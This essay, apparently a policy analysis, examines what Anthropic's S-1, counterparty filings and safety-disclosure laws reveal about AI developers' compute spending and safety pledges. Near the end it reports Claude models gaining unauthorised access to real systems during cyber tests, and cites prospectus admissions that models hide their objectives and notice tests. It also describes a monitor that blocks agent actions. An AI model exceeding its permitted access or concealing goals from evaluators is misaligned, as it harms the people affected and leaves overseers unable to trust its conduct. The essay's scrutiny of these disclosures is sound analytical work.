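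The S-1 also let outsiders check the revenue run-rates that Anthropic had been announcing for years. A run-rate is roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so a company can inflate it by picking a good month. InterCapital lists run-rates of $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion early in the second quarter of 2026. If sales had grown at a steady percentage rate between those dates, first-quarter revenue would have been about $4.4 billion, slightly less than the $4.73 billion that Anthropic reported in the filing. So the run-rates it announced seem to have been honest.

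### Why the commitment totals differ

Readers of Anthropic's S-1 disagreed by hundreds of billions of dollars about how much compute the company had committed to buy. Purchase commitments aren't yet expenses, so the $8.9 billion expense figure doesn't include them. Anthropic disclosed its commitments in several places, and in October it left the overall total blank.

Global Data Center Hub distinguishes four amounts that Anthropic has committed or expects to spend. By 30 June, Anthropic had committed to $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchases and signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started. New and amended agreements after that date added about $245 billion of minimum obligations. Anthropic also expected to spend $125–150 billion on TPUs, Google's AI chips, between 2028 and 2031, but left this estimate out of its table of commitments. Adding the four amounts gives $957–982 billion,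 which overstates the total because some of them overlap.

| Published total | What it seems to count |
|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum purchases signed by 30 June, without leases |
| $441 billion | Unclear |
| $475 billion | Contracts with cloud companies, some at their maximum value |
| $518 billion | Unclear; purchases signed by 30 June plus later additions make $511 billion |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements plus the TPU estimate |
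| $637 billion | Unclear; at least two different sums come close |
| $750 billion | Cloud contracts, chip deals and up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| About $800 billion | Probably purchases and leases, including later additions |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases, 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The same total, updated on 10 November |

Kahn's $475 billion total is the easiest to reconstruct. It includes $389.9 billion for four suppliers, which exactly matches the sum of the figures in three other reports. Rijo gives $114.5 billion for the October commitment to Google. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds SpaceX deals worth up to $120.5 billion. Two smaller cloud companies,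 Nscale and Lambda, make up the rest of Kahn's total. Anthropic owes the money to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. The SpaceX amount seems less certain because it is given as "up to" $120.5 billion, but Kahn's total counts all of it.

Forlini's own total is $567 billion, starting with $417 billion of deals that Forlini says Anthropic signed on 31 December 2025. That date must be wrong, because Anthropic's minimum purchases and leases that had not yet started came to at most $104.8 billion on that day.

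The total in The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* could have been calculated in at least two ways, and the number alone doesn't show which was used. June's purchases, the later additions and the low end of the TPU estimate add up to $635.6 billion. The cloud contracts plus $160 billion of TPUs bought through the chip company Broadcom add up to almost the same amount. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill* (2026) shows that the $750 billion figure, which came from a leaked draft of the prospectus, included agreements that Anthropic was still negotiating.

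Anthropic resolved most of this in November by supplying the missing figure. The latest total is $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and half of it is due after 2030. The total is still a poor measure of compute because some of the power and data centre contracts last 20 years, with Anthropic paying for the fuel, whereas the chip leases from Broadcom last five. Much of the money will therefore pay for buildings and electricity over several generations of chips. The $70.7 billion due within a year is a better guide to how much compute Anthropic will have soon, and it is 1.8 times the company's annualised third-quarter compute spending.

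The confusion lasted about a week and did little harm, as far as anyone can tell. But all these readers had the same document, most were professionals, and some still published totals nobody can reconstruct. A standard line for compute commitments, with a fixed cut-off date and separate columns for leases and cancellable contracts, would have prevented nearly all of the confusion.

### Reading a company through other companies' filings

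In a counterparty filing, a supplier, customer or investor reveals something about another company. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 filings naming Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026. Anthropic had published none of its own by then. Most of the filings came from investment funds listing their holdings, but a few came from companies that sold Anthropic compute.

SpaceX's prospectus was the most revealing filing. It disclosed that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, through May 2029 for capacity in two data centre clusters, Colossus and Colossus II. SEC staff reviewing the draft asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contract itself as a material agreement. Outsiders therefore knew the size of one of Anthropic's bills months before the company published any accounts.

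They also knew that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. The contract can fairly be described as worth $45 billion over three years or, if Anthropic could leave after 90 days, as a firm commitment of only about $3.75 billion. By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had signed further deals that brought the maximum to $120.5 billion. SpaceX also reported its first profit as a public company that month. Parekh attributes the profit to SpaceX's AI business, and much of that business is rent from one customer.

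The biggest suppliers reveal the least about their contracts with AI developers. TeraWulf, a small data centre company, filed an 8-K about a 20-year lease to Anthropic of roughly 401 megawatts in Kentucky, because a contract that size is material to a company as small as TeraWulf. Google's contract with Anthropic is far larger, but before the S-1 it appeared in Google's filings only as an unnamed part of a backlog worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Materiality depends on the size of the company that files, so a developer that buys from very large companies may barely appear in their filings. Size doesn't explain every omission, however. CoreWeave, a mid-sized cloud company, announced a deal with Anthropic in a press release, with a reported value of $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 SEC filings. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt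 for Anthropic's chips and named Anthropic in the press release, but then called the beneficiary "a customer" in its 8-K.

The rise in Anthropic's value caused revaluation losses in its own accounts, while its investors' filings show gains. Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly on its Anthropic shares.

Outsiders can estimate OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's filings, even though OpenAI still publishes no accounts. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and accounts for it by the equity method, so each quarter it records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own results. Dividing Microsoft's share of a loss by the fraction of OpenAI that it owns gives an estimate of OpenAI's total loss.

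For July to September 2025, Microsoft recorded a loss of about $4.1 billion from OpenAI before tax, which reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. Microsoft put its stake at 32.5% before the dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds, and at roughly 27% after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The arithmetic is:

- $4.1 billion ÷ 0.325 = $12.6 billion
- $4.1 billion ÷ 0.27 = $15.2 billion

OpenAI therefore lost between $12.6 billion and $15.2 billion in three months. News reports at the time often gave $11.5 billion, which comes from dividing the after-tax $3.1 billion by 27%. That figure is too low because the $3.1 billion is net of Microsoft's tax saving, which doesn't affect OpenAI's loss.

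A leak later made it possible to check the estimate from Microsoft's figures. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, put its revenue at $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion and its net loss was $60.4 billion. The net loss averages $15.1 billion a quarter, in line with the estimate, but the operating loss averages only $5.2 billion. Much of the net loss is likely to have been revaluation of the kind that Anthropic later reported, so outsiders who used the estimate to measure how fast OpenAI was burning cash probably overestimated it by a factor of two or three.

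The method also fails whenever the ownership changes. In October to December 2025, OpenAI added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income because the restructuring had changed the book value of Microsoft's stake. Applying the method to that gain would wrongly imply that OpenAI had suddenly become very profitable.

### From dollars to chips

A spending figure in dollars is a rough measure of compute, and simple arithmetic turns it into chips:

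average number of chips = expense ÷ (price per chip-hour × hours in the period)

Anthropic's $8.945 billion comes to about $2.06 million for each of the 4,344 hours in the first half of 2026. If it paid $2 an hour per chip, it used 1.03 million chips on average. At $4 an hour, it used 515,000. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD that provide different amounts of computing power per hour, so researchers usually count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

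Converting Anthropic's spending into compute requires a price per chip-hour, which Anthropic doesn't disclose. Its contract with SpaceX gives an upper limit. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to clawdbytes (2026), a digest of an Epoch AI analysis, and Anthropic rents all of it plus part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. If the contract covered only Colossus 1, the price would be $5.71 per chip-hour. If the rented part of Colossus 2 were as big as Colossus 1, the price would be $2.85. Big customers with multi-year contracts generally pay less than the advertised price, and some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders, who might have reasons to offer unusual terms.

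Prices can change a lot in a single quarter, so growth in spending can differ from growth in compute. Anthropic's $9.863 billion for the third quarter is $4.47 million an hour, which at $2 per chip-hour would buy the use of 2.23 million chips, more than twice the first-half average. But $5.0 billion of it went on expensive short-term capacity. If that capacity cost $4 per chip-hour, it amounted to 566,000 chips and the rest of the money bought the use of 1.1 million, for a total of 1.67 million. Spending per hour would then have grown by 117% from the first-half average, but the number of chips by only 62%. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis based on the filed figures, shows spending rising from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Growth in compute is harder to estimate because the price per unit fell for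 years and has recently risen for at least some of what Anthropic buys.

The expense line covers more than working chips. Its name includes "infrastructure", which may include storage, networks and other costs. Much of Anthropic's capacity also comes under contracts that require payment regardless of use, so it may pay for idle chips. If a tenth of the money went to other things and 15% of the chips were idle, the 1.03 million chips would fall to about 790,000 in use. Idle capacity probably isn't a big problem at the moment, because Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had.

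Companies that own their chips need a different calculation. A developer that buys a chip spreads the expense over the years it expects to use the chip, which accountants call depreciation. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year, or 57 cents an hour, if spread over six years, and $1.14 an hour if spread over three. Two developers with identical data centres can therefore report depreciation that differs by a factor of two, solely because they estimate different useful lives for their chips. This problem already affects SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta. Anthropic mostly rents, and spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but it has begun leasing chips directly and housing them in dedicated data centres, so the problem will grow.

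With two more assumptions, the same arithmetic gives an estimate of the number of operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Real jobs achieve only a fraction of that, called utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data. At $2 an hour, $8.945 billion buys 4.47 billion chip-hours. With 30% utilisation, that comes to:

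4.47 × 10^9 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations × 0.3 = 4.8 × 10^27 operations

If compute cost $2 an hour, the $6.5 billion that Anthropic didn't spend on serving customers over six months bought around 3.5 × 10^27 operations. At $4 an hour, it bought half as many. California's law on frontier developers covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the $2 estimate is enough for about 35 training runs at that threshold. At $4 an hour and 20% utilisation, it would be enough for 11. The accounts don't show whether Anthropic used the compute for one giant training run or thousands of small experiments.

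### What a standard for compute accounts would need

Financial accounts describe a company, which makes it hard to use them to apply a legal threshold to a particular model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) notes that laws increasingly use a model's development cost or compute as a proxy for how capable and dangerous it is, and that ambiguities in how to count these could create loopholes. It proposes seven principles for an accounting standard, which should make gaming harder, avoid discouraging developers from reducing risks, and be consistent across companies and countries.

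Compute thresholds need rules about what counts. Suppose a developer trains a huge model and then uses its answers to train a smaller one that is almost as good. If only the second round of training counts, the smaller model can stay below the threshold even though most of its ability comes from the larger one. If compute for safety tests also counts, a developer just below the threshold could stay there by testing less.

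Financial accounting has nothing like this. US accounting rules cover when Anthropic must record a lease and how it must value a convertible note, but there is no standard definition of a chip-hour. Most of the problems in the previous calculation could be fixed by a note to the accounts that listed the chip-hours the company paid for, by type of chip, and how many went to customers, went to research or sat idle. An auditor could test the totals against suppliers' invoices, and the split against a sample of jobs on the cluster. The note wouldn't need to include prices, so it would reveal less to rivals than many contracts do, although rivals would certainly like to know how a developer divides its compute.

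Such a note would help most with companies that do many things besides AI. When Epoch AI launched its database of who uses AI chips, it estimated that Google DeepMind had the use of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Google's audited accounts haven't narrowed that range, which is wide because nobody outside the company knows how it divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

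### Checking the figures against power and satellite images

Outsiders can estimate a developer's chip count from the power capacity of its data centres, without knowing any prices. Epoch AI converted the total capacity OpenAI disclosed to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch thought that Anthropic had significantly less than OpenAI at the end of 2025 but had probably passed 1 million by spring 2026. That fits the estimate of 1.03 million from the expense line at $2 an hour, and suggests that $4 is too high. The agreement is encouraging because only one of the estimates relies on spending, but each could plausibly be 1.5 times too high or too low.

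The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) put Anthropic's power capacity at 2 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 and projected more than 30 by the end of the decade. The 2026 figure would have put Anthropic level with OpenAI, which had given its own capacity as about 1.9 gigawatts for 2025. That contradicts Epoch AI. 22V Research based its figure on announced deals and concedes that the timing could be imprecise, so it may include capacity that wasn't yet running. Dollar commitments have the same problem, because a contract signed today may deliver chips in 2028.

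Analysts can catch that kind of error with satellite images, because a data centre that doesn't exist can't appear in them. Analysts, including Epoch AI's, look for cooling equipment on and around the buildings. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity limits how much power the chips can draw. If a site can remove 300 megawatts of heat, and each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and the building, the site can run around 210,000 of them. Construction permits and power contracts help narrow the estimate. Analysts can therefore check, months before the next filing, whether SpaceX has roughly the cluster it describes to investors.

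Estimating compute from satellite images works much less well for Anthropic, which rents most of its compute from companies with many other customers. A photograph of an Amazon data centre doesn't show whose jobs are running inside. To find that out, outsiders still need Anthropic's or Amazon's accounts, and neither company publishes the number of chips. Satellites also can't distinguish training from serving, because chips give off heat during both.

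Outsiders do best by combining these methods. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* describes a database of chip sales that uses financial reports and company disclosures to estimate how many chips of each type exist, how much power they use and what they cost. If a developer claimed to have 5 million H100-equivalents while its accounts showed $9 billion of compute spending in six months, it would be paying about 41 cents an hour for each, far below any plausible price. Outsiders would spot an exaggeration that large within a day, but they would probably miss a 30% overstatement.

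## Whether filings can check safety spending and safety promises

Outsiders can estimate roughly how much compute a developer has, but many safety promises concern how the developer uses it. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, and outsiders still can't establish whether the company is keeping it.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In its announcement *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. A new Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead the work, and OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute. It said the new team's work would add to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safe.

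OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people ten months later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't comment, but Leike wrote publicly when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

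One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The percentage also applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and its compute was growing fast. If OpenAI had secured 100 units a year by then and its total use tripled every year, it would use 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units over the four years. Setting aside 20 units a year would come to 80 units, or 2% of the total, and 5 units a year would come to 0.5%. Anyone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would have expected 800 units, which is 10 to 40 times as much.

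In July 2024 five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). OpenAI replied that it was upholding the pledge and that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the pledge as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported.

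OpenAI was right that it hadn't reserved the compute for a single team. But in 2023 it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and listed the safety of current models as separate work. By 2024 it was describing the pledge as covering safety in general. That promise is much easier to keep, because work OpenAI needed to do anyway to sell ChatGPT could count towards it.

Witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later testified about its safety teams. Campbell, a former employee, described learning that OpenAI would dissolve two of them, according to Piedmont Exedra. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, listed the remaining teams and said that others had taken over some of the dissolved teams' research. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) gives the headcount in its title. Testimony is better evidence than a blog post because a court can compel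 it under oath, but a headcount doesn't show how many chips the teams had.

No public filing would have shown whether OpenAI kept its pledge. OpenAI filed no 10-K, its charity's Form 990 left out the company's costs, and Microsoft's filings showed only a share of OpenAI's losses. Even if OpenAI had filed a 10-K, it would have given a single total for research and development. Checking the pledge would have required comparing a yearly count of the chip-hours spent on superintelligence alignment with the chip-hours OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

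Securities law would have been another obstacle, because it punishes false statements, and a promise isn't false merely because the company later breaks it. An investor would have to show that OpenAI never meant to keep its promise. If OpenAI had to file a progress figure every year, each figure would be a statement of fact that could be false when the company signed it.

### Why accounts have no safety line

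US accounting rules sort a company's costs mainly by business function, such as research, sales, administration and the cost of serving customers. Starting with their 2027 accounts, listed companies will have to follow a new standard and break these totals down into items such as employee pay and depreciation. Readers may then learn how much of a developer's research spending goes to salaries, but not what the researchers worked on.

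Accounts largely serve to help investors and lenders judge profits and debts. A dollar spent on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, reduces this year's profit as much as a dollar spent on advertising. Accountants also prefer categories they can check against documents, and an invoice for compute doesn't show why the developer bought it.

Securities rules require companies to disclose material capital spending on environmental control facilities, and require mine operators to report safety citations and deaths in their 10-Ks. These items are easier to define than AI safety because a smokestack scrubber is a physical object with one main purpose, and government inspectors write the mine citations.

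Existing rules could sometimes make a developer publish a safety figure, though they weren't written to. Listed companies must publish any significant expense figure that their chief executive regularly receives as part of a segment's results, even if they have only one segment. If a developer's chief executive received a safety total every month, and it was large enough, the auditor might insist that the company publish it. A developer that wanted to avoid this could stop preparing the total, and then neither the public nor the chief executive would have it.

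### One budget, several safety shares

Suppose a developer has a $1 billion research budget. The table adds one kind of work at a time to the definition of safety.

| Work | Cost, millions of dollars | Safety share if this row and those above it count |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 50 | 5% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 40 | 9% |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | 60 | 15% |
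| Security against theft of the model | 100 | 25% |
| All other research | 750 | |

The classification of every row could reasonably be disputed, because each kind of work serves both safety and commercial purposes. Tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon also show how good it is at biology, which drug companies want to know. Refusal training also helps sales. Any company with valuable secrets would pay for security, but security also protects the public, because a thief who stole a dangerous model could remove its safeguards. Even interpretability, the easiest to classify as safety work, helps engineers fix faulty products.

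The reported share also depends on the denominator. If the developer also spends $2 billion on serving customers, the $50 million of alignment and interpretability research is 1.7% of its total spending. The developer could therefore truthfully report any share from 1.7% to 25%, a fifteenfold range, without changing what it spends.

Some costs are only partly safety costs, however safety is defined. Anthropic runs a system that checks what its AI agents are about to do and blocks dangerous actions. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that the system had blocked about 0.002% of them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). These checks use compute, and they guard against both a model that has escaped human control and ordinary mistakes, such as deleting a colleague's files.

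Accountants would need a rule for allocating the cost of work that serves both safety and commercial purposes. One option is to assign each job to its main purpose. An auditor could test that, though staff would soon learn to label jobs the way their managers preferred. Another option is to count only what the developer would not have spent if it didn't care about safety. If a developer spent $60 million on refusal training, and customers would have demanded $45 million of it anyway, only $15 million would count. This is closer to what the public wants to know, but it depends on a guess about what the company would otherwise have done, which an auditor has no good way to test.

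A workable disclosure might be "chip-hours used for research on preventing loss of control or mass-casualty misuse, as a share of all chip-hours paid for during the year". The rule would have to list which research counts and specify how to divide the chip-hours of jobs that also serve other purposes. It should use all chip-hours as the denominator, because if it used only research chip-hours, a developer could raise its share by moving other experiments out of the research category. A developer that changed its definition would have to recalculate earlier years, as companies already do when they reorganize their reporting segments. An auditor could check the figure by comparing the labels on a sample of jobs with the code that ran and with the researchers' records.

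Publishing the rows of the table separately would be better still. Regulators might argue for years about whether refusal training is safety work, but a reader who thinks it isn't could subtract it. Without a standard of this kind, developers could adjust their safety share at least as easily as charities can adjust the program ratio they report.

### The figures developers have published

In September 2026, Anthropic published the share of its AI research and development compute that went to safety, in a web post rather than a filing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how compute is divided. Safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes'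 *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI took about 12%.

Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on compute for purposes other than serving customers in the first half of 2026. If all of that was research, and if the July week was typical, safety work used roughly $390 million of compute in those six months, or 4.4% of the company's total compute expense. Both assumptions are shaky. A single week could fall just before or after a big training run, which would change the share a great deal.

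Anthropic also said, as IT之家 reported, that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share of compute doesn't measure the whole effort. This is self-serving but probably true. Suppose a developer spends $800 million on research compute and $200 million on researchers, with 6% of the compute and 20% of the researchers working on safety. Safety then gets $48 million of the compute and $40 million of the pay, or 8.8% of the total budget. The developer could quote 6%, 8.8% or 20% as its safety share. If the public rewarded a high compute share, the easiest way to raise it would be to run safety experiments wastefully.

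Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed that month, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The omission may be innocent, since one week's estimate is too limited for a document on which people base investments. But a false figure would also expose Anthropic to far more liability in a prospectus than in a web post. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, which may be a better check than the prospectus or the web post.

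The public could use a filing to check one large safety promise quite well. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its foundation pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", which means making society better able to withstand the dangers of AI. A charity's Form 990 includes a schedule of its grants to American organisations, with each recipient's name, the amount and the purpose. Anyone could add up the AI grants, though they would have to decide which ones count as resilience. The pledge also had no deadline, so a slow start wouldn't prove a breach. Still, a grant has an outside recipient who can confirm receiving it, unlike chip-hours that a developer assigns to its own staff.

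### Whether a 10-K would show a delayed training run

Other safety promises aren't about money. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

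A delay like this would barely affect Anthropic's accounts. The company spent $9.863 billion on compute in the third quarter, or about $107 million a day, so six weeks of compute costs roughly $4.5 billion. Suppose the delayed run would have used a fifth of it, worth $900 million. Anthropic has several options for the spare chips:

- If it runs smaller experiments on them, the cost stays in research and no line changes.
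- If it uses them to serve customers, $900 million moves from research to the cost of serving customers, and revenue may rise.
- If it leaves them idle, it still owes whatever its contracts require regardless of use.
- If it rents less short-term capacity, total compute expense falls by up to $900 million.

Even the last case would be hard to spot. The 10-K will give a total for 2026, which had already reached $18.8 billion by September, so the saving would be less than 5% of it. Anthropic's compute expense was larger in the third quarter than in the previous two quarters combined. A reader who noticed slightly slower growth at the end of the year could attribute it to lower prices, late deliveries or weaker demand.

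A deeper problem is that accounts can't show a delay, because they record what happened and not what the company had planned. Outsiders never saw the original start date, and the run might have slipped anyway because a data centre wasn't ready. To check the claim of a delay, someone would need the cluster's logs and a schedule that Anthropic wrote before deciding to delay the run. They would also need a definition of "smaller-scale", because a developer could do a lot of useful preparation for a big run in many medium-sized ones.

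Anthropic could describe the delay in the text of its 10-K, and it might have to, because management must discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on results. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. A long delay would therefore be material, but six weeks at the start of a process that takes months may not be, especially if the company can make up the time later. No item on Form 8-K covers postponed training runs.

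If Anthropic did put the delay in its 10-K, the filing would add legal liability for lying but no evidence that the delay was real. That liability would be a serious deterrent, because senior executives would have certified the document and an employee who knew that the company had never planned to start before January could report it to the SEC. But the 10-K isn't due until the end of March 2027, so on the announced schedule the pause would be over before the filing came out.

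### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's prospectus gives far more space to risk than investors are used to. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Length alone is weak evidence of candour, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves, and investors can't easily sue over something they were warned about.

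Anthropic's disclosures about its own methods are more useful than its warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which got most of the attention but repeated what its executives had been saying for years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's admission that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned models could undermine that work. Anthropic also wrote that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". In the draft that Reuters saw, it called models' possible awareness of its tests a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety.

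A company that markets itself on safety has little to gain from admitting that its safety tests are getting less reliable, so these admissions are fairly credible. They also give readers reason to be more cautious about the reassuring test results that any developer publishes with a new model.

Most risk factors say only that something "could" happen, which nobody can disprove. Such a warning becomes testable when the event has already happened. In 2018 Alphabet discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' data, and then reported in its 10-Qs that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million. An AI developer that warned that models could escape its controls, while concealing that one already had, would risk a similar lawsuit.

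Anthropic had disclosed incidents of roughly this kind before it filed. On 30 July 2026 it reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a misconfigured outside test environment let the models reach the internet. Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to flaws in the models, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes that followed. Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing five days after Anthropic's report. Someone who relied only on securities filings would have waited nearly three months for Anthropic's first filing.

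The prospectus sometimes disclosed news quickly. Rijo reported that in the amendment of 2 November, one week after the original, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This would trigger extra safety rules. The disclosure is much better than a general warning about extinction because it describes a specific event that the company said might happen soon, and outsiders can later check whether it happened and whether the extra rules followed.

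Anthropic's prospectus described the cost of safety to investors but gave no figures. It called the company's safety efforts "resource-intensive", described their returns as uncertain, and said the company had to divide limited funds between compute, talent and safety. It also said a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it wouldn't slow down on its own. A month later, Anthropic announced the six-week pretraining delay. Either the prospectus was a poor guide to what the company would do, or the delay was too short to count as slowing down.

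The strongest evidence in the prospectus that Anthropic has suffered for a principle comes from a dispute with a customer. As Nolan recounts, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the fight could drive customers away. Outsiders can confirm all of this from court records and government statements without trusting Anthropic's account of its motives or its bookkeeping.

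Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its directors must balance shareholders' profits against "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", as the company explained on the cover pages of its prospectus. This legally allows them to spend money on safety but doesn't require any particular amount. The company also assesses itself against its charter in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). It plans to publish one every year, which is more often than Delaware law requires. The trust that can elect most of the board adds a commentary, which isn't assurance, though it helps that the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

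### What safety-disclosure laws require instead

Since 2025, governments have created a separate set of disclosure rules for AI safety. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table lists the main duties of the largest developers.

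| | Published | Sent to a public authority | Financial content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Critical incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | $500 million revenue threshold |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework | Critical incidents within 72 hours; registration | $500 million revenue threshold; statement of ownership |
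| EU code | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to deal with the risk | Framework, model reports and serious incidents | Training compute and energy, on request; a duty to resource safety work |

None of these rules requires a developer to publish what it spends on safety. The American revenue thresholds determine which companies are covered, but a company above the threshold need not reveal by how much it exceeds it. New York's ownership statement may help regulators identify who controls a private developer, but it doesn't cover spending.

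The EU code comes closest to OpenAI's 2023 pledge. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing the most serious risks appropriate staff, money and compute. The code doesn't put a number on "appropriate", and the public has no right to see the budget. But the EU's AI Office could ask for it, which an outsider reading a 10-K can't do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

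*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on which California based much of its approach, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended a policy of "trust but verify". It called for developers to publish more and for ways for independent parties to verify safety claims. California's SB 53 does much more about publication than about verification. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to hire any. Illinois has gone further and will require audits.

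Unlike securities law, SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and it bars materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is doing so. If OpenAI had written its 20% pledge into such a framework, falling short would itself have been a violation, and nobody would have had to prove that the pledge mattered to investors. The statute also protects employees who report certain dangers or violations.

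Developers can easily avoid this trap by leaving numbers out. They can also change the framework, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote its voluntary safety policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to hold back training if its safeguards weren't adequate. The penalties are also small, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties.

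In an early accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as "high", and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on harmful aims of its own, which OpenAI hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also act independently for long periods. The group could make the allegation only because OpenAI had to publish its framework and follow it. But OpenAI had written the rule, rated the model and interpreted the ambiguous wording, and outsiders had no independent measurement with which to check its judgement.

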